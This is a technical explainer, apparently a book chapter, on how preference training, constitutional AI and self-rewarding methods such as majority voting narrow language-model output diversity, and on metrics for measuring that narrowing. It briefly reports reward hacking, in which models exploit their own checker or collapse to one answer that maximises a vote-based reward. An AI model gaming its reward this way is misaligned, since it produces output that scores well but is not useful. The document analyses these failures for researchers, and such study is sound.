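Suppose a model can answer a prompt in style A or style B, and 60% of people prefer A. An accurate reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model uses style A for three reference models.

| Share of A in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
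|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% | 97% |

The last column uses the penalty weight from the main runs in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). At that weight, a modest majority for A is enough to give it almost all the probability at the optimum, even if the reference model rarely used it.

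A 60–40 split between A and B can mean that 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A slightly more often. Both populations produce the same comparisons on average, so the reward model learns the same gap and training removes B in both cases. Disagreement is common in practice. Xiao and colleagues cite rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier RLHF projects that used trained labellers.

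Always choosing A is sensible if each person sees one response and the model has no information about their tastes. In the first population, it suits 60% of people. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives people their preferred style only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But if each person sees two responses and picks one, the mixed model offers the preferred style 76% of the time, while always using A still offers it only 60% of the time. As with pass@k, variety helps when someone can choose among several samples. Variety also matters when the model's answers are meant to represent a population's views.

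### Preference collapse and matching regularisation

Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when training virtually disregards minority preferences. They point out that without a penalty, even a 51–49 split leads to a model that always gives the majority's choice.

They mainly criticize the KL penalty. Suppose β is 1. If the reference model uses style A half the time, the optimal model uses it 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. If the reference model uses A only 1% of the time, the optimal model uses it 1.5% of the time, so the penalty preserves a bias against the style that most people prefer. Neither a perfect reward model nor a different divergence from the same mathematical family would fix this.

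To see how strongly reference models favor some responses over others, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. One was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may be the reason, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below 1. That possibility weakens the result as evidence that the model favors particular styles or opinions. Any one long response is improbable, but a model may still write long responses often because there are so many possible ones.

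Their remedy, preference matching, looks for a bonus R(π) that makes the optimal probabilities proportional to exp(r). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives

r + R(π) + πR′(π) + λ = 0.

Matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant, so R(π) + πR′(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. R(π) = −log π satisfies this. Its average is the model's entropy, so the method maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. In the example, it gives 60% A and 40% B regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

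The theory fails when applied to all possible text, because nearly every sequence of tokens is meaningless and an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over meaningless sequences. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the trained model's output had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. A perplexity of 2,344 is equivalent to picking each token from 2,344 equally likely options, and the resulting text did not read naturally.

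Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy bonus only for responses whose probability under the reference model exceeded a threshold, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They measured how far each trained model's preferences between pairs of responses differed from the reward model's. With β = 1, the conditional method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B.

But the conditional method made outputs less varied by the paper's own entropy measure. Entropy was lower than with standard RLHF in all nine settings tested, which combined three thresholds with each of three values of β. In the run that reduced the divergence to 1.57, entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 for standard RLHF, and responses were more than twice as long. Matching a reward model's preferences does not necessarily increase diversity, because if the reward model strongly favours one kind of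 response, a model that matches it perfectly will mostly produce that kind. The experiment also measured agreement with the reward model, not directly with people.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Even if people agreed about quality, their choices could still favour conventional responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this "typicality bias" enters the reward. They write the reward as

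r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise,

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α measures how much raters favour text that the base model considers likely. Substituting this into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

When α = 0, training doesn't change the relative odds of equally useful responses. Any positive α shifts probability toward the ones that were already more likely, so the bias acts as a tiebreaker. This effect is stronger when β is small.

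Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, checking whether the response with the higher average log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured probability with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07.

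An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality multiplied the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above raised the chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. The bias also appeared in an analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for differences in correctness.

A simpler test covered four other preference datasets and five base models. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of these datasets, so replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias.

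These estimates need care when applied to the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Suppose two equally useful responses are each 100 tokens long, and the base model makes one three times as likely as the other. With α = 0.57, the likelier response gets 0.006 more reward, and at β = 0.05 its odds rise from 3 to 3.4. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would raise the odds to more than 800,000. The bias has a much larger effect when one response is conventional and the other unusual. If their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.5, the reward gap is 0.285, and training multiplies the odds by about 300.

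The HelpSteer result also doesn't prove that familiarity causes the higher ratings. Likely text may be clearer or better organised, which a correctness rating would not capture. In that case, training would still favour conventional responses, but some of the change would be a real improvement. Collecting more ratings would not show whether familiarity is the cause, nor would it remove the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that biases shared across raters persist as the preference dataset grows.

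### Comparing SFT and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of how the stages of RLHF affect diversity and generalisation. They trained LLaMA 7B models to summarise Reddit posts. One model had only SFT, and another had SFT followed by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This let them separate the effect of using a reward model from the effect of training on its scores.

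GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. Best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both Reddit posts and news articles. None of the models had seen news articles in fine-tuning, and all three lost a similar amount of quality on them. RLHF did best on a second task, following instructions. Its advantage in generalisation was clearest on instructions with several steps, the hardest change from the training data.

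To measure diversity, they drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT ones, both in word sequences and in meaning. A third measure, which looks for contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also reduced diversity across different posts, though by much less. Best-of-16, which also uses the reward model, was about as diverse across posts as SFT, or more so, on the first two measures. The reward model alone therefore cannot explain the loss across posts, which suggests that the reinforcement learning step is responsible. The same patterns appeared in OPT models of several sizes.

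Changing the KL penalty did not recover the lost diversity. Kirk and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher weights made the summaries of each post less diverse and generally worse. At the theoretical optimum, a heavier penalty keeps the model closer to the SFT model, so these runs probably ended some way from that optimum. Yue and colleagues found a similar mismatch between theory and results when they added a small penalty to GRPO. Developers should therefore test whether a stronger penalty helps in their own setup.

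Initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work poorly on long responses, and RLHF models also tend to write longer ones. Their evidence for a loss of diversity comes only from summarisation. From that evidence, they suggest that SFT may be better for uses that need varied outputs, such as story generation, while RLHF suits chatbots that have to handle unfamiliar requests.

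Later work has made it harder to attribute the loss of diversity to RLHF alone. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity from the SFT model onwards, so their comparison does not show how much diversity SFT had already removed. Dang and colleagues found large losses during SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 depended on the training that preceded it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates diversity in next-token predictions from diversity in complete outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

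SFT does not always narrow a model either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that a model can end up less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset. Preference training is more consistently known for narrowing models. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) says that preference-training objectives often concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred responses.

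### Constitutional AI

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, and with tens of thousands of them, it is hard to tell what a model has been taught. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a model guided by a short list of written principles, but kept human judgements of helpfulness.

The method starts with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful. This model answers a prompt designed to elicit harmful content, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It is then prompted to criticise its answer according to a principle, and prompted again to rewrite the answer accordingly. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each revision. They generated four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary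 helpful responses.

The fine-tuned model next writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model takes both responses and a randomly chosen principle, and estimates the probability that each response is better. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these estimates and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

| Step | What the method scores | How variety can fall |
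|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | Nothing, since every revision goes into the training data | One model rewrites all the answers, so its habits of phrasing recur |
| SFT on the revisions | Nothing, since the model imitates the revisions | The new model learns those habits |
| AI comparisons | Which of two responses better fits a principle | One feedback model's tastes replace those of many raters |
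| Reinforcement learning | The preference model's score for each response | Small gaps in score become large gaps in probability |

Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not improve the revisions' harmlessness scores. They expected more principles to make the revisions more varied, which would give reinforcement learning more kinds of response to explore, but they did not measure diversity. If they are right, shortening a constitution makes revisions less varied in a way that harmlessness scores don't show. *C3AI* (2025), which presents a method for choosing principles, built an effective constitution from 15 of an original 58.

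Models overtrained with reinforcement learning used stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most of the harmful prompts, including ones where it made little sense, so their responses became less diverse across prompts. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction, using many principles instead of one, and making the feedback model's labels less extreme. They judged the improvement by reading the responses.

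When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave one answer nearly all the probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the implied gap to at most 0.41, the same as in the example with styles A and B. The smaller gap slows concentration but does not prevent it, because with β = 0.05 even a gap of 0.41 leads to nearly 100% A at the optimum.

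The method made responses less uniform in one respect. An earlier model trained on human feedback often gave a stock refusal to sensitive questions, because raters had rewarded evasion. The constitutional model was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. Some uniformity therefore comes from what the raters or principles reward, and a developer can reduce it by changing the instructions.

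The 2022 recipe is one way to train on written principles. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book groups it with other kinds of AI feedback, including rubrics, which are criteria for a particular prompt, and covers character training and model specifications separately. Rubrics could preserve more variety than overall comparisons, since several different responses may meet every criterion and receive the same score. A rubric that also rewards a particular style would lose this advantage.

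### Constitutional training on a small model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, which is much smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model in the original work. The model criticised and revised its own answers, and Zhang then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revised conversations. Next, GPT-4o chose one response from each pair, and Zhang used DPO instead of a preference model and reinforcement learning.

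The share of attacks that drew a harmful response fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score on a test of conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46, and some of its responses ended by repeating the same polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang calls this "model collapse", but it was a decline in basic text quality. The experiment did not measure whether different responses to the same prompt had become more alike.

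Zhang traced the repetition to the supervised stage, where many of the revisions contained repeated emojis. The model apparently learned from these to repeat whole sentences, though Zhang did not test this explanation by retraining on cleaned data. Zhang also attributed the failure to the model's size, but the experiment differed from the original in its training algorithm and feedback model too. The experiment still shows why developers should read a sample of revisions before training on them, since this method has no verifier to reject bad ones.

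### Several rounds of preference training

Evidence on repeated preference training is thin. The experiments by Kirk, Xiao, Bai and their colleagues, and the one on Llama 3-8B, each applied the training once. Wu, Li and Liu measured diversity over five rounds that included iterative DPO, but only on maths, code and multiple-choice questions with known answers.

In theory, replacing the reference model after each round can undo a careful choice of penalty. If a model starts out choosing equally between answers A and B, β = 1, and 60% of people prefer A, the model chooses A 60% of the time after the first round, which matches people's preferences exactly. That share then rises to 69% after two rounds, 88% after five and 98% after ten.

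The original form of preference matching would stay at 60%, because it does not use a reference model. The conditional form uses the reference model to decide which responses receive the entropy bonus, so a style below the threshold could still shrink from round to round.

Narrowing also makes new comparisons less informative. When a model uses A 60% of the time, 48% of randomly sampled pairs contain both styles. At 98%, only about 4% do, so raters have few chances to show that they like B. A developer who collects comparisons every round can track this percentage with little extra work, and can add responses from an earlier model if it falls too far.

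## Training on rewards the model gives itself

Answer keys, test suites and human raters add information that the model did not produce. Some problems have no known answer, and others are too expensive to check, so researchers also derive rewards from the model's own outputs. The model then both produces and judges the answers, so training is likely to reward any mistake that the model makes often.

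Most of these methods use one of three signals. The first is the model's own grades. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model writes several answers, grades them and then trains on the results. The second is a majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL, 2025), the model answers each problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The third is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own words.

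### How a majority vote removes the right answer

Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 15. A model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, 15 in 30%, and other numbers, each rarely, in the remaining 30%. With enough samples, 12 wins the vote. Every solution that ends in 12 then scores 1, and every correct solution scores 0.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. If the most common answer has probability p, the optimal update raises it to

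p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The table follows the example through three such updates at β = 0.5, with the newest model as the reference model each time.

| | Probability of 12 (wrong) | Probability of 15 (right) | Chance that 64 samples include 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | about 100% |
| After one update | 83% | 8.4% | 99.6% |
| After two | 97.3% | 1.3% | 58% |
| After three | 99.6% | 0.2% | 11% |

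With an answer key, the same three updates would have raised the probability of the right answer from 30% to 99.4%. In real training, each update moves only part of the way to the optimum, so the change takes many more than three.

He et al. prove that training on majority votes leads to a single final answer per problem if the most common answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. The model then produces only solutions that reach that answer, in their original proportions. If the answer is right, exact updates therefore preserve the mix of correct solutions, as they do with an answer key. Limited sampling and the gradient's bias toward common answers can still narrow the mix.

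Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which is not always right. In the example, 15 gets more votes than 12 about 29% of the time with eight samples, but only about 15% of the time with 64. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes, accuracy collapsed within 180 steps in runs with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps in runs with 16. Runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data without collapsing.

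A model trained on its own votes can become more accurate than a majority vote of the original model. On AIME 2024, a vote among 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, and after TTRL the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. This would be impossible if the most common answer never changed, so it must have changed on some problems, probably because training on one problem affects others. In a separate experiment with a confidence reward, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, and the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on.

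He and colleagues also conclude that TTRL lets the model solve a broader range of problems. Comparing single answers with votes cannot show this, because the original model may have produced the right answers too rarely to win a vote. Testing the claim would require comparing pass@k for both models.

### Rewards for confidence

A confidence reward can narrow the mix of correct answers even when the model is always right. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model, the optimum raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. Raters' bias towards familiar text also raises these probabilities to a power. At β = 0.5, the exponent is 3, so the odds between two correct answers go from 3 to 1 to 27 to 1. A majority-vote reward would leave those odds unchanged if both reached the same final answer.

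He and colleagues compared four confidence rewards with majority voting, tuning each one separately on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | What scores highly | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from an even spread over the vocabulary | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Answers became too short |
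| Average log-probability | Likely tokens, averaged over the answer | The model repeated itself |
| Negative token entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | The model repeated itself |

Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer 0.003%. Averaging the probabilities removes this advantage, but repeated text is easy to predict, so the model can raise its average by padding an answer with repetition.

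These rewards mostly reinforce the answers the model already tends to give. He and colleagues trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, rewarding average log-probability. The correctness of the greedy answer changed on only three problems. On the other 22, the model gave its original answer a higher probability, whether that answer was right or wrong.

### The generation-verification gap

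A model's own judgements can improve its answers only if it accepts correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f).

Here J is average accuracy, f is the model that writes the answers, and g is the model that checks them. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Accepted correct answers are then 54% of all its answers, and accepted wrong ones are 20%. So 73% of the accepted answers are correct, and the gap is 13 points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

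The gaps that Song and colleagues measured were usually smaller than this. They sampled 128 answers per problem from base models and checked them in several ways, including asking the model for the probability that an answer was correct and having it reason briefly before giving a verdict. With the second method, Qwen-1.5 7B had a gap of 4.1 points on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 53.2%. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had almost no useful gap with most methods.

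The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% of them but had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap. A puzzle that is easy to check in theory may be too hard for a particular model to check.

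#### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the current model answered the GSM8K problems and judged its own answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones it accepted. They also tested updating the model with preference pairs.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four model sizes. On the harder MATH problems, this took about four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave a probability instead of a reasoned verdict, the gap nearly vanished after one round. Some of the accuracy gained in the first round came only from putting answers in the required format.

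Over these rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to identify rare correct answers as correct and converges on wrong ones, as in the example with 12 and 15.

#### Replacing the verifier

They tested this explanation by repeating the 7-billion-parameter run on GSM8K with two other verifiers. Pass@k at large k did not fall when they used the true answers to choose which solutions to keep, but it fell much as before when Qwen-1.5 72B judged the solutions. A stronger judge still accepts some wrong answers, and repeated training can concentrate the model's outputs on them.

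This seems to conflict with studies in which diversity fell even when training used an answer key. Wu, Li and Liu found that correct answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations over five rounds of such training. The choice of metric may explain the difference. Song and colleagues measured only pass@k, which does not depend on how many methods a model uses, so their run with true answers could have lost methods without a drop in pass@k.

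The metric cannot explain every disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also used pass@k, and their RLVR-trained models fell below their base models at large k. Problem difficulty may matter. If the success rate on an easy problem falls from 50% to 10%, pass@64 is still 99.9%, but a fall from 2% to 0.2% on a hard problem lowers pass@64 from 73% to 12%. The model in Song and colleagues' test already solved about half of GSM8K on one attempt, while many RLVR studies use competition problems. RLVR runs also make many small updates on fresh samples instead of a few rounds of fine-tuning. Song and colleagues did not repeat the test with true answers on harder problems, so it does not show which difference is responsible.

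### Long runs with majority voting

Majority voting can work as well as an answer key at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a method much like TTRL, taking a vote among 32 answers to each problem. They used three training sets and tested on other competition problems. With two of the sets, MATH and past AIME problems, the best accuracy roughly matched that from training on the true answers. With all three, it was about double the base model's.

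The third set, called DAPO after the recipe it was published with, has about 17,400 competition problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the final level reached by training with true answers, and then dropped sharply. The same happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data. As accuracy fell, agreement among the answers and the KL divergence from the base model both rose suddenly.

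After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the problem. This maximises the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote. The collapse also shows that token entropy can be a misleading warning sign, since entropy was very high while the final answers had almost no variety. A developer should also track what share of the sampled answers match the most common one, and whether unrelated problems are getting the same answer.

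He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with all five of their rewards. They varied the sampling temperature, batch settings, KL penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination of settings for majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Before the collapse, majority voting reduced token entropy faster than training on true answers did.

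Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. He et al. argue that such penalties suit a fixed reward but cannot stabilise one that changes with the model. Shafayat et al. recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks, so the method still needs a few labels even though it doesn't train on them.

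The timing of the collapse also indicates how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. He and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards agreed with the true ones. This happened at step 34 for OLMo-2-7B, which gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024 when trained with true answers, and at step 383 for Qwen3-8B-Base, which gained 17.1. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains. With settings that speed up the collapse, measuring this step used less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train all seven models on true answers.

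Self-judgement worked for longer on Countdown, a number game whose answers are easy to check. Players combine given numbers to reach a target. In work by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models checked their own answers, and their verdicts were used as rewards. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit the checker, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. The base version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

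### Small training sets

A small training set can prevent accuracy from collapsing. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but runs with 512 or more did not. Accuracy on other competition problems improved even when they trained on 32 problems chosen because the original vote was almost always wrong. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without changing it much elsewhere. They therefore call voting on a small set of test problems a safe application.

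That conclusion concerns accuracy, and a run can be safe in that respect while losing most of its diversity. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers. They compared majority voting alone with their own method, EVOL-RL, which adds a reward for novelty.

| | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@16 |
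|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority voting | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

After training with majority voting as the reward, the model's pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems were identical. It solved five of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25, so extra attempts no longer helped. On the 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, both scores were lower than before training.

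### Adding a reward for novelty

EVOL-RL keeps the vote but gives different rewards to solutions on the same side of it. Solutions that reach the majority answer score between 0.5 and 1, and other valid solutions score between −1 and −0.5. An output without a valid final answer scores −1. Within each range, a solution's place depends on its novelty,

u = 1 − (s + m)/2,

where s is its average similarity to other solutions on its side of the vote, and m is its highest similarity to any solution in the sample. An embedding model measures the similarities, and the method rescales u to run from 0 to 1 on each side. A near-copy of another majority solution therefore earns about half as much as the most unusual one.

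The method also adds an entropy bonus and raises the upper clipping limit, so that a rare solution with a high advantage can gain more probability from each batch. Like several other methods, it rewards diversity explicitly, but here diversity also affects the quality of later votes.

The novelty reward cannot correct a wrong majority vote by itself. In the example above, every solution ending in 12 would still score higher than every solution ending in 15. But unusual minority solutions are penalized less, and the entropy bonus helps keep them in the sample, so the right answer might still become the most common as the model changes.

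Zhou and colleagues checked this by taking the problems where the majority vote was wrong and measuring the share that had at least one correct sampled answer. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with majority voting alone and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL.

The novelty reward accounts for only part of the gains. When training on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 41.9% to 34.8%. When training on AIME 2024, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 from 42.0% to 37.4%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 27.8%. A developer who copies only the novelty reward may therefore get much less than the full improvement.

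There is also some evidence that EVOL-RL preserves different ways of solving a problem. A larger model compared pairs of correct solutions to the same AIME 2024 problems and judged that 11% used different approaches before training and 22% afterwards, though these figures rest on only 25 and 51 pairs. However, when Zhou and colleagues used EVOL-RL to train Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME 2024, the model's pass@16 on those problems fell slightly, from 39.4% to 38.1%. Training with majority voting lowered it much further, to 20.0%.

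The same additions also helped when the reward was based on the true answers. Compared with ordinary GRPO on the MATH training set, they raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025. Accurate labels alone therefore did not give the model the widest coverage it could reach.

### Questions the model writes itself

A model can also write its own training questions, and then the questions can lose variety as well as the answers. R-Zero, a method from 2025, alternates between training two copies of a base model. One copy learns to write problems of suitable difficulty, and the other learns to solve them, with the majority answer treated as correct.

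Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe the question writer's reward as

min(s, 1 − s) − λ × (repetition penalty),

where s is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. The first part is highest when exactly half of them agree. The problem with the answer 15 would earn 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, even though the solver's vote on it is wrong. The reward therefore steers the question writer towards problems on which votes are often unreliable.

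The repetition penalty groups similarly worded questions in the current batch and lowers each one's reward according to the size of its group. It doesn't count questions from earlier rounds, so the question writer can return to old material. It can also miss questions that are worded differently but need the same method. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits leads to the same equations as one about vehicles and their wheels.

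As R-Zero trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, even though a falling repetition penalty made the questions look more varied. Li and colleagues call this "diversity illusion". The solver's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

Their own method, R-Diverse, makes two changes to the penalty:

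- It stores questions from all earlier rounds and penalises new ones that are too close to any single stored question or to the collection as a whole. It also mixes some stored questions into the solver's training data.
- It compares methods of solution instead of wording. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with the story details removed, and an embedding model measures how similar the programs are.

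With both changes, the solver's average score kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, which is lower than R-Zero's. The final score was 49.6 without the stored questions and 50.5 without the comparison of methods, so either change alone avoided most of R-Zero's decline.

The questions also stayed difficult. The solver they targeted got between 47% and 51% right on sets of 200 questions from each round, judged against GPT-4o's answers. Translating questions into code suits maths, but Li and colleagues note that it may not work in fields that are harder to formalise. Their benchmarks measure accuracy rather than pass@k, so the results show that varied questions kept the solver improving, but not whether its solutions to each question stayed varied.

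## Measuring diversity and finding where it was lost

A model's outputs may lack variety because of its pretraining, the examples it was later trained to imitate, the reward, or the way someone prompts the finished model. A developer can narrow down the cause by sampling from every saved version of the model under the same conditions and finding the training stage where the outputs became more alike.

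### A procedure for comparing checkpoints

1. Choose several hundred prompts that the training data did not contain. Cover tasks that training targeted and tasks that it did not.
2. Fix the number of samples per prompt, the temperature, the maximum length and the format of the prompt.
3. Sample from the base model and every checkpoint, including the ones just before and just after each training stage.
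4. Separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Where there is no verifier, discard outputs that are irrelevant, incomplete or incoherent.
5. Measure diversity among all the outputs, then among the correct ones alone.
6. Compare each checkpoint with the one before it, prompt by prompt.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, kept only prompts to which every model gave at least 30 usable responses. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs, which is correct because extra samples for one prompt don't show how the model answers others.

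Step 5 needs care because checkpoints differ in how many problems they solve. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measures diversity on every problem with at least two correct responses out of eight, so a weak checkpoint's score comes mostly from easy problems, while a strong checkpoint's score also includes harder ones. A developer can avoid this by using only problems that every checkpoint answers correctly at least, say, four times, and comparing exactly four correct answers from each. This method leaves out problems that a checkpoint has stopped solving, so it should be used alongside pass@k.

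### The metrics and their blind spots

| Metric | Rises when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Outputs share fewer phrases | Paraphrases of one idea count as variety |
| Embedding distance | Outputs differ in topic and general meaning | Differences in detail, layout or method may barely register |
| Vendi score | Embeddings spread in more directions | It shares the weaknesses of the embeddings |
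| Logical contradiction | Outputs disagree with one another | Incoherence looks like a range of views |
| Pass@k | The model solves more problems at least once | One method scores as well as five |
| Token entropy | The model is less certain of each next token | Mistakes, wording and methods all contribute |
| Effective number of correct methods, exp(H) | The model uses more methods, or uses them more evenly | Someone has to decide which solutions share a method |

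**Word sequences.** A simple count of distinct word sequences depends on length, since long texts repeat themselves more. Karouzos and colleagues therefore divide the number of distinct sequences, U, by the number expected if all T sequences were random draws from a vocabulary of size V:

U / [V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T)].

With V = 100,000 and T = 2,000, the expected number is 1,980, so 990 distinct sequences would score 0.5. This score is averaged over sequence lengths from one to five tokens. Self-BLEU, another common measure, is lower when outputs are more varied. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) defines it as the average overlap between each output's word sequences and those of the other outputs for the same prompt.

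**Embeddings.** Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of outputs, so identical outputs score 0. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings for meaning at only 0.42, and with those for form at 0.14, which was not statistically significant. For meaning, matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61, and even a measure of word overlap reached 0.54. The exact ranking of these measures is uncertain with so few pairs, but embedding distance clearly misses some of what readers notice.

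An embedding distance also means little without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) raises this objection to a well-known claim that language models converge on the same answers to open-ended questions. The paper attributes much of the measured similarity to topic, since two answers to the same prompt share a topic whoever writes them. For a training run, the natural comparison is the base model, and human answers to the same prompts are a useful second one.

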